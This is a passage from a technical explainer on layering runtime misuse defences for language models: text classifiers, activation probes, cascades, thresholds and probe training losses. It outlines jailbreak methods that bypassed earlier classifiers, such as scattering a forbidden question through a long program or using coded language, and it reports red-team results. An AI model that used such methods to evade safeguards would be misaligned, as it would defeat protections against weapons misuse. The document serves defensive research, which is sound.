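# Combining runtime misuse classifiers with interpretability tools in language models

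## Runtime misuse defences, interpretability tools and what layering them means

A runtime misuse defence is a safeguard that operates while a language model is serving users, to stop people from getting the model's help with serious harm, chiefly cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The two main kinds are text classifiers and probes. A text classifier is a separate model that scores how harmful a conversation is from its text. A probe is a far smaller classifier that uses the guarded model's activations instead of text. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes in order to reply. Probes come from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and some of the largest developers now run them alongside text classifiers. Combining the two is worthwhile only if each catches harm that the other misses, and if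 the computation and false alarms are acceptable to the developer.

### Misuse, jailbreaks and the limits of refusal training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and people who want the answers anyway look for jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes these as unusual ways of prompting a model so that it bypasses its safeguards. For example, an attacker might scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble and answer it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that this method got past an earlier Anthropic defence.

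Many jailbreaks work on only some questions, but developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed answers. They reason that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need help at many separate steps and could not check whether the advice was right, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of little use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would have to put in much more effort and would get worse work from the model.

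Refusal training alone does not stop enough jailbreaks. When Sharma and colleagues tried jailbreaks on a Claude model, it refused only 14% of them without classifiers, and the system refused more than 95% with classifiers. Training has improved since then. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. The Anthropic and OpenAI tests differ, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even at 91.5%, about one attempt in twelve gets through, and an attacker can rephrase and try again. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training methods not robust enough to rely on, so they turn to monitoring.

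Monitoring is difficult because the same request can be innocent or dangerous. Both defenders and attackers scan code for vulnerabilities, whether to fix them or to break in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the blood pressure drug captopril to show why the subject of a question is a poor guide to its purpose. The scientists who developed the drug began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A monitor that blocked every mention of toxins would also block a good deal of legitimate medical work.

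### Where each detector reads

Suppose a user types, "Write a program that copies itself to every computer on this network." Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through the model's layers, usually several dozen, and each layer revises every vector using information from earlier tokens. By the middle of the model, the vector for "network" carries information about the whole sentence, including the part about copying. These vectors, one for each token at each layer, are called activations. The model uses the last token's activation at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

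A text classifier runs outside the model it monitors. It can read the user's request before the reply begins, and the reply as it is generated. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier updates its score after every token and cuts the reply off once the score is too high. An exchange classifier reads the request and the reply together, which helps when the reply makes no sense or looks harmless on its own. Each of these classifiers is itself a language model and has to process the text from scratch.

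A probe takes its input from the layers. In the simplest version it multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant, and the function σ converts the sum, called the logit, into a score p between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the guarded model has already computed h. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small external classifier needs roughly 8 billion.

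The model computes a new vector at every token, so a probe can also raise an alert mid-sentence. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) shows its probe's scores on nineteen consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero, rises through the request and crosses the alert threshold before the model begins its answer.

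A text classifier can guard any model, since all models produce text, but it requires the computing of a second model. A probe needs little computing but works with only one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model it guards, because activation patterns differ between models.

### Thresholds and error rates

To turn scores into decisions, the developer sets a threshold and the system acts on everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and a harmful case that it misses is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. The refusal rate is the share of all production traffic that the safeguard finally blocks.

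Take an invented service with 100,000 exchanges a day, of which 20 are harmful, and a single detector that blocks whatever it flags.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 of 20 | 1,000 of 99,980 | 90% | 1.0% | 1.02% |
| 0.9 | 14 of 20 | 50 of 99,980 | 70% | 0.05% | 0.064% |

At the lower threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the service blocks more than fifty harmless exchanges for every harmful one because harmful exchanges are so rare. The higher threshold reduces that to fewer than four but lets four more attacks through. Kramár and colleagues account for the rarity of harmful exchanges when choosing a threshold by weighting the error rate on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

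Other developers accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic's classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this band wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm is less disruptive than a refusal would be. The right threshold therefore depends on how a false alarm affects the user as well as how much harm a miss could do.

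A developer can count refusals on live traffic, but nobody knows how many harmful exchanges that traffic contains. Recall therefore has to be measured on labelled test sets, and it depends on how difficult the set is. OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity for the GPT-5.6 monitors, on examples it chose to be challenging. Recall also means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Alfano and colleagues, who work at the developer Reflection AI, therefore set the threshold so that the detector flags at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. With thresholds set this way, their probe catches 93.1% of harmful passages, and a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 catches 72.7%. The harmless sessions were hard cases, so the 5% figure does not predict the refusal rate on everyday traffic, where flagging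 that much would ruin a product.

Recall on a fixed test set also does not measure how well a defence holds up against someone who keeps changing tactics. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. However, its testers had help that real attackers lack, including live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

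### Four ways to combine defences

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part to a more accurate detector that uses more. The share it passes on is the escalation rate. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 are checked again and 50 are refused. Refusing 5.5% of all requests would make a detector useless on its own, but that rate works very well for a first stage because the second stage clears most of what was escalated. The cascade saves compute, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed that of its first stage. Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. Their probe clears exchanges with low scores and flags those with high scores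 without further review, and a language model decides the ones in between.

An ensemble combines the detectors' scores, often as a weighted average, before the system decides whether to block. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.7, scores of 0.95 and 0.55 average 0.75, so the system blocks the exchange. Scores of 0.75 and 0.20 average 0.475, so the exchange goes through, even though the first detector alone would have blocked it. Real systems tend to average logits, but the principle is the same. In this way, an ensemble can both reduce false alarms and catch more attacks, provided its detectors make different mistakes.

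Developers can also run detectors in parallel and let any one of them block. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, released in early 2025, worked this way, with one text classifier on the input and another on the output. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in the next. If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both. But false alarms add up, and two detectors with a false-positive rate of 0.1% each can together block almost 0.2% of harmless traffic.

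That calculation depends heavily on the detectors being independent. Detectors trained on the same examples may miss the same prompts, and attackers will search for those prompts. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to decorrelate them, as the company puts it. This makes shared failures less likely, but only testing can establish how common they remain.

In the last arrangement, researchers study stored conversations or test cases offline to find where a runtime detector goes wrong, then improve it without adding anything else to the live system. They can use slow and costly methods because no user is waiting. Fable 5 launched with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost every question in the field. Anthropic then rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, took advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained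 it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. An interpretability tool could help at this stage, for instance by showing researchers which features of a harmless question triggered the classifier.

Working systems mix these arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose second stage is an ensemble. OpenAI runs several fast classifiers in parallel on GPT-5.6, and any of them can send a conversation to a slower model, which makes the decision.

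### Two meanings of interpretability

Probing began as a diagnostic technique. Researchers trained simple classifiers on a trained network's activations to learn what information each layer held, a method Kramár and colleagues trace to 2016 work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Using the same method to detect misuse requires only new labels that mark examples as harmful or not. The probe then finds a statistical signal, a weighted sum of the activations that tends to be high on the examples people labelled harmful and low on the others. It does not show why the sum is high or whether the model uses that signal in composing its reply.

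A probe's training labels determine what it detects. OpenAI, for example, has classifiers on activations that detect only whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the activations as reflecting something like the thought "this seems harmful" and the probe as tapping the model's gut intuitions. That description may help lay readers, but a probe's accuracy is not evidence for it, because a probe could score well by picking up a topic or writing style that correlates with harm in the training data.

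Mechanistic tools are meant to break the model's computation into parts that people can understand and to show how those parts produce the output. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a short list of active features, many of which people can interpret. A researcher might find one feature that responds to pathogens and another that responds to requests for step-by-step instructions, then switch one off and see what happens to the reply.

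The evidence that interpretability can strengthen a misuse classifier is stronger for probes, where developers have working systems and measured results. The case for mechanistic tools is much less settled, and they may fit best in offline analysis.

### Why the combination became practical

The first Constitutional Classifiers showed that text classifiers could stop most jailbreaks, but they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with a million requests a day, that increase would mean 3,800 extra refusals daily, most of them presumably of harmless requests. The added compute and false alarms were greater obstacles to wide use than missed attacks.

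Probes made it possible to screen every exchange and run a classifier that needs more computing only on the few that required it. By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published systems that combine the two. Anthropic says its version adds roughly 1% to computing, measured against Claude Opus 4 traffic. Google DeepMind found that a probe backed by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars. Google has since added misuse probes to its Gemini products. OpenAI followed in July 2026 with GPT-5.6. When the activation classifiers on its two larger versions detect a warning pattern, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful.

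## Building the text classifiers

Anthropic has described each step of how it builds text classifiers. Staff write a policy in plain language, and a language model generates harmful and harmless conversations from it. Anthropic then trains another model on those conversations and sets a threshold using harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues introduced the procedure in early 2025, and Anthropic was still using the main steps in August 2026, when it retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier.

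### Writing the policy

Anthropic calls the policy a constitution. The one Sharma and colleagues published is about chemical weapons. It covers the most tightly controlled substances under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at every stage from acquiring ingredients to delivering a weapon, as well as ways to evade export controls and suppliers' checks.

The constitution also lists topics the classifier should allow. These include ordinary chemistry like soap making, everyday requests like workout plans, and non-chemical crimes like counterfeiting money. Such crimes are listed as harmless because this classifier has to detect only chemical weapons, and without these examples it could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

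Adding the data generated from the harmless list made the classifiers over 40% more robust to attack. Harmless examples help catch harmful ones because they allow a lower threshold. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms down, so it misses more attacks.

Two lists are not enough when the same work serves both attackers and defenders. The technology news site IT Brief reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and that its safeguards respond differently to each.

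### Generating the training conversations

Ordinary models refuse to write harmful examples, so Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which it has not trained to refuse. This model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies to them. It still refuses sometimes, so a second model removes the refusals, which would train the classifier incorrectly if they were labelled as harmful replies.

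Language models then produce many variants of each conversation by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the system prompt, or wrapping it in known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. Each variant keeps the original label because its meaning hasn't changed. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on more data and more kinds of variation generally caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate.

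For a prototype, the team also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, which improved the classifier. They left this kind of data out of the next version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and blurred the boundary.

Synthetic text also carries traces of the model that wrote it, and a classifier may respond to those traces instead of to the harm. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 monitoring systems, ran into this problem with its test data. A small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful examples, some of which another Mistral model had generated. After a model from outside the comparison paraphrased the synthetic examples, its score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Anthropic's paraphrasing may reduce the same risk in training. Harmless conversations written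 by people are also useful, and Anthropic collects some from contractors.

### Training on partial replies

The 2025 input classifier was a language model that judged conversations by predicting the next word. Its input was a template that described the policy, presented the conversation and ended just before the verdict, which the model predicted as either "harmful" or "not". This worked better than adding a new output layer, perhaps because the model was already good at predicting words.

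Sharma and colleagues added a new layer to the output classifier, which has to give a score at every token. The layer computes a weighted sum of the classifier's own activations, much as a probe does with the guarded model's activations. However, the whole classifier is trained for the task, whereas a probe uses activations that the guarded model computes for other purposes.

The training labels apply to complete replies, but the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. If z_t is the logit at token t, the score used in training is

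p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_t))

The weight ω starts at 0, where the classifier learns from each token's score separately, which keeps training stable. It rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, and from then on only the highest score so far counts. For example, token scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. This matches the system in use, where one score above the threshold ends the reply and a later low score cannot restart it.

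A classifier that recognises a harmful reply only near its end gives little protection, because the user has already read most of it. Sharma and colleagues therefore cut each reply where the classifier would have stopped it. Of 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, only 117 had revealed harmful information before the cut.

Classifiers also performed better when built on a model fresh from pretraining than on one already trained to be harmless. One proposed explanation is that harmlessness training teaches a model a notion of harm that may conflict with the constitution. Such a model might classify all discussion of explosives as harmful, even when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

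### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. They measured false positives on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusals. On WildChat conversations with several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate. The limit was 5% on the other test sets.

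Their prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. The improved version, with classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals and is fairly imprecise. The compute figure is an estimate from token prices, and it assumes that the output classifier reads each finished reply once instead of scoring it as it streams.

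An average over all traffic also doesn't show how often specialists are wrongly blocked. The improved classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. They blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, in addition to those Claude itself refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same robustness, so some of the errors came from a limited understanding of chemistry.

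The threshold also depends on what the guarded model can do. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model is more capable in that field. Changes to the policy can offset part of the extra blocking that a wider margin causes. For instance, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Judging the reply in context

The 2025 system used one classifier for the request and another for the reply, and neither had access to the other's text. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by scattering the parts of a harmful request through a long input, as in the earlier computer program example, or by getting the model to answer in coded language. A reply about food flavourings looks harmless to a classifier without access to the request, where the user explained that the flavourings stand for chemicals.

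Sharma and colleagues had anticipated some of this and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. But it had to recognise the code in advance, and if it failed, the output classifier was unlikely to decipher the answer.

These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74%. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. Because the loss varies between attacks, an attacker who keeps trying may find one that weakens the model less.

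The exchange classifier replaced the input classifier and made the separate output classifier unnecessary. It reads the request, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. Because it still has the request in context, it can spot a split request when the model begins to reassemble it, and it can interpret coded words using the user's explanation. It stores its computations on the request so that it doesn't have to reread everything for each batch. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

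The rate of serious jailbreaks fell by about half in red-teaming, where testers act as attackers. But the testers found only two serious jailbreaks against the new classifier, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The exchange classifier gave better protection than the earlier pair of classifiers but required 50% more computing, because a model the size of Claude Haiku processes both the requests and the replies. In the earlier pair, a model of that size processed only the requests, and a smaller one processed the replies.

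### A cascade of two text classifiers

To reduce running costs, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much to run and screens all traffic. The main classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, screens only the traffic that the smaller one escalates, which is about 10% of the total.

The team set the two thresholds differently. For the second stage, which decides whether to refuse, they used harmless conversations and chose a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. For the first stage, they lowered the threshold until it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their red-teaming data. The first threshold can be this low because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check. Its reliability depends on how well the red-teaming data covers possible attacks, since a new kind of attack could still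 score below it.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |

The cascade matched the exchange classifier's rate of serious jailbreaks with less than a fifth of the compute. Part of the saving comes from the second-stage model, which is newer and better optimised and cut compute by a factor of three on its own. The small first-stage classifier still reads every exchange and accounts for about 77% of the remaining compute.

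The system in the first row has the same basic design as Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system, but it refused only 0.073% of traffic, while theirs increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The comparison is loose because the policies, models and traffic differed, but much of the fall in refusals probably came from retraining and new thresholds before the exchange classifier was added.

### Fine-tuned classifiers or prompted models

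A developer could skip most of this work by giving a capable general model the policy and asking whether a conversation breaks it. The developer could then change the policy by editing a document, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would require them to generate new data, retrain and test again. Anthropic's revision of the Fable 5 biology classifier took several weeks, although part of that time was spent consulting experts, which either approach would have required.

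Prompted models also benefit from a carefully written policy. In tests on posts from the social network Bluesky, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that giving models detailed rules with reasons led to fewer needless flags than giving them only category names. Sharma and colleagues' harmless list has a similar effect, but through training data.

Early evidence favoured fine-tuning over prompting. Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, which they prompted with instructions alone, with instructions to reason first, or with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused less harmless traffic and used less computing than Sonnet did with any of these prompts. Adding examples improved Sonnet's results but made the prompt longer.

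Later comparisons are more mixed. When Waibl and colleagues tested plainly harmful and harmless requests, the best specialised and general models were about equally accurate, and the specialised ones typically ran five times faster. General models did better on prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Specialised models wrongly flagged a median of 50% of harmless requests written this way, compared with 14% for general models, apparently because the specialised models reacted more to a prompt's form than to its purpose. Waibl and colleagues did not test Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic does not offer as a separate product. Training those classifiers on harmless examples from a detailed policy may prevent some of these errors.

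Their test is also too small to show which approach is better at the very low false-positive rates that a large service needs. The plain-request set has 300 harmless examples, so a detector that flags none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 1%. Anthropic aims for about 0.1%. Some specialised models perform poorly even at 1%. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers finance, medicine and law, found that two versions of the Aegis guard model caught fewer than half of harmful prompts and only about 35% of harmful replies at that rate.

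The rarity of harm also affects which detector is best. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of content moderation models, expresses the cost of a detector as

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

Here π is the share of traffic that is harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful cases missed, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the hypothetical service described earlier, with 20 harmful exchanges in 100,000, a miss would have to be about 5,000 times worse than a false alarm for a one-point gain in recall to offset a one-point rise in the false-positive rate. A miss may well be that much worse when the exchange gives help with a biological weapon, but not when the harm is milder. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, dedicated guard models gave fewer false alarms than general models but did not consistently miss fewer harmful cases, so they are most attractive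 where harm is rare and not catastrophic.

Some newer models combine the two approaches. They are trained to apply whatever policy the developer supplies at run time. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two of them. On a strict test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once, the larger one scored 46.3%, while the general model it was built from scored 32.5%. Small models can also apply policies supplied at run time. The 4-billion-parameter model in *AdaGuard* (2026) scored 88.2 on this task, close to the 88.8 of a much larger general model.

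OpenAI nevertheless reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for new or changing harms, for subjects too subtle for small classifiers, and for cases where examples are scarce or speed matters less. Reasoning about every message would be slow and use a lot of compute, so OpenAI runs its internal version of the model as the second stage of a cascade. It sometimes runs that model in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes if the model judges the content unsafe.

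## Training a probe on the model's activations

A developer can train a probe on the same labelled conversations as a text classifier. The developer runs each conversation through the guarded model, collects the activations, and fits the probe's weights so that its scores match the labels. The guarded model stays unchanged. The developer also has to choose how to combine many token scores into one decision, which layers to read, and which conversations to train on. These choices can greatly affect how many attacks the probe misses. In Google DeepMind's tests, one probe missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts, while another, trained on the same data, missed 3%.

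### A linear probe at every token

The linear probe described earlier turns the activation h_t at each token t into a score:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the same for every token. Training searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(p) for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Confident mistakes influence the weights most, because a harmful example adds 4.6 to the loss if its score is p = 0.01 but 0.01 if its score is p = 0.99.

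The labels describe whole conversations, so the developer needs a way to connect them to tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues began with the simplest method, which was to average the activations over all the tokens in a prompt and train the probe on that single vector. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons, and a guarded model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. This probe did worse than the smallest text classifier in the comparison, which needed 0.6% as much computing as the guarded model. The dangerous part of a long prompt may be very short, and averaging dilutes it.

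The team got much better results by training the probe in the same way but using it differently. They scored every token separately and kept a moving average of the scores:

m_t = 0.5 · p_t + 0.5 · m_{t−1}

The prompt's score is the highest value m reaches. Suppose p stays near 0 until a harmful passage begins and then jumps to 0.9. The moving average m climbs to 0.45, 0.68 and 0.79 over the passage's first three tokens, however much harmless text came before. Single tokens vary more than averages, so this version also needed stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

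They also tried a suffix probe. They added a passage to the end of the prompt asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and the probe read only the activation at the last token. The added question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token. They roughly estimate that processing the extra text adds 3% to the model's computing.

Both probes detected attacks better than a text classifier that needed 2% as much computation as the guarded model, but not as well as one that needed 9%. The team also retrained only the last layer of a copy of the guarded model, so the copy shares all its earlier layers with the original. The copy detected attacks about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the guarded model's size. On data like the training set, it had a much higher loss than fully trained classifiers that performed equally well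 on the test attacks. The larger model's activations seem to have helped the copy handle unfamiliar attacks.

These results came from fixed test sets. Some of the attacks came from human testers, but those testers had been trying to defeat a different defence on different models. The small text classifiers might have improved with longer training. The probes judged only prompts, so the study did not show whether they could stop a harmful reply partway through.

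Anthropic has since developed a method that resembles the suffix probe but has the model write out its answer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude responds with a brief safety assessment. The server has already stored the model's computations on the conversation, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few words. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the classifier considered high priority. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it cannot interrupt the reply as a probe can.

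### Why whole-conversation labels mislead

To interrupt a reply, a probe has to give sensible scores to unfinished text. Suppose each word is one token, and the training data contain "How to grow anthrax", labelled harmful, and "How to grow tomatoes", labelled harmless. If the developer copies each label onto every token, "How to grow" is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The activations at those three words are identical because the model has not yet reached the word that differs, so the probe minimizes its loss there by giving each word a score of 0.5.

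The probe's score correctly estimates how often this opening leads to a harmful request in the training data, but the detector should let the opening pass because it is harmless in itself. A probe trained in this way gives uncertain scores to many innocent openings. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, so the probe misses more attacks.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to deal with this. They averaged the logits of neighbouring tokens, and they gave tokens with high scores more weight in the loss. If z_t = w · h_t + b is the logit at token t, the average over a window of M tokens is

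z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

They set M to 16. The score is high only when the evidence persists over several tokens, so one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

The loss for the whole exchange is then a weighted sum:

L = Σ_t a_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here y is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The weights a_t add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score is highest. The constant τ controls how evenly the weight is spread, from only the top score when τ is very small to all tokens equally when it is very large. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The sum leaves out the first M − 1 tokens because they do not have a full window behind them.

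The table shows the four-word example with a window of two tokens. The probe gives the first three words a logit of −3 and the last word a logit of 5. The last two columns apply these scores to both the harmful request and the harmless one to show both kinds of mistake. For the harmless request, the 5 is an error.

| Token | Logit | Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if the request is harmful | Loss if the request is harmless |
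|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How | −3 | | | | |
| to | −3 | −3 | 0.018 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| grow | −3 | −3 | 0.018 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| anthrax / tomatoes | 5 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| **Equal weights** | | | | 2.14 | 0.47 |
| **Softmax weights** | | | | 0.41 | 1.27 |

With equal weights, the harmful request has a loss of 2.14, almost all of it from "to" and "grow". Training on this loss would raise the scores of those harmless words. The softmax weights reduce their contribution to almost nothing, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. For the harmless request, the softmax weights nearly triple the loss because most of the weight falls on the one false alarm. This suits a detector that monitors a reply as it appears, since a single alarm is enough to stop the reply.

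The weights have to favour high scores, not just any score far from zero. Otherwise they would also emphasise the logits of −3 and penalise the probe for correctly recognising a harmless opening.

Once the probe is in use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average like the one in the 2025 study. The server then has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits. They did not train with the moving average, so the rule used in deployment differs slightly from the one used in training.

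### What each change contributed

To find out how much these choices mattered, the team trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges produced by human red-teamers who had not contributed to the classifiers' training data. The team set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat. An attack counted as successful if it drew out a harmful reply and was never flagged by the probe.

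Probes trained with neither averaging nor softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one improved the result, and adding both gave the best result. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse.

The combination also beat the loss that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier. During training, that loss comes to count only the highest score so far, so training can then adjust the probe through only one token in each exchange. The softmax weights also favour the highest scores, but they let several tokens contribute.

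The choice of layers also made a substantial difference. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer into one long vector, so the probe could use them all at once. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against this probe, and more succeeded with every smaller selection of layers. This may be because no single layer holds all the useful information. Early layers may stay closer to the wording of a request, while later ones may carry more about its meaning or the coming reply.

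The probe reached its best performance with about a quarter of the exchanges available for the text classifiers, and more training data did not help. Replacing yes-or-no labels with graded scores from a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 made no difference either. A linear probe has few weights to learn, so extra examples of the same kind may not improve it further.

The finished probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of Anthropic's two text classifiers and nearly as many as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. This is a much stronger result than in 2025, when the best probes performed between classifiers that needed 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so the gain does not come from the new training method alone. The later study also covered replies, not just prompts,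 and included the probe in a complete system that human testers attacked directly.

The 1.4% figure may be too favourable because a flag counts as a successful defence even if it comes near the end of a reply. The team also cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result does not show how well the probe would work on much longer inputs.

### Why probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones

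Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens. Their main difficulty was very long inputs, where an attacker could place a harmful request among several software projects. To imitate this, they put harmful requests before, after or within large collections of code. They built harmless prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained nearly all the probes only on much shorter inputs.

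Averaging fails here because the harmless tokens in a long prompt outweigh a short harmful request. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, each with a logit of 5, and every harmless token has a logit of −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, as it would be without the request. In the tests, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

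An attention probe is more flexible because it learns which tokens to emphasise. A small neural network first converts each activation h_t into a new vector y_t. The probe then computes

score = Σ_t a_t · (v · y_t), where a_t = exp(q · y_t) / Σ_s exp(q · y_s)

The learned vector v determines how harmful each token appears, and the learned vector q determines how much weight that token gets. A probe usually has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results.

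The attention probe works well on short prompts, but its weights must add up to 1, so many harmless tokens can together outweigh a few harmful ones. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. Together, the harmful tokens have over 99% of the total weight in a 40-token prompt, but only about 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt. The probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

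### Pooling methods for long inputs

Kramár and colleagues developed a design called MultiMax, which takes the highest-scoring token for each head instead of an average:

score = Σ_heads max_t (v · y_t)

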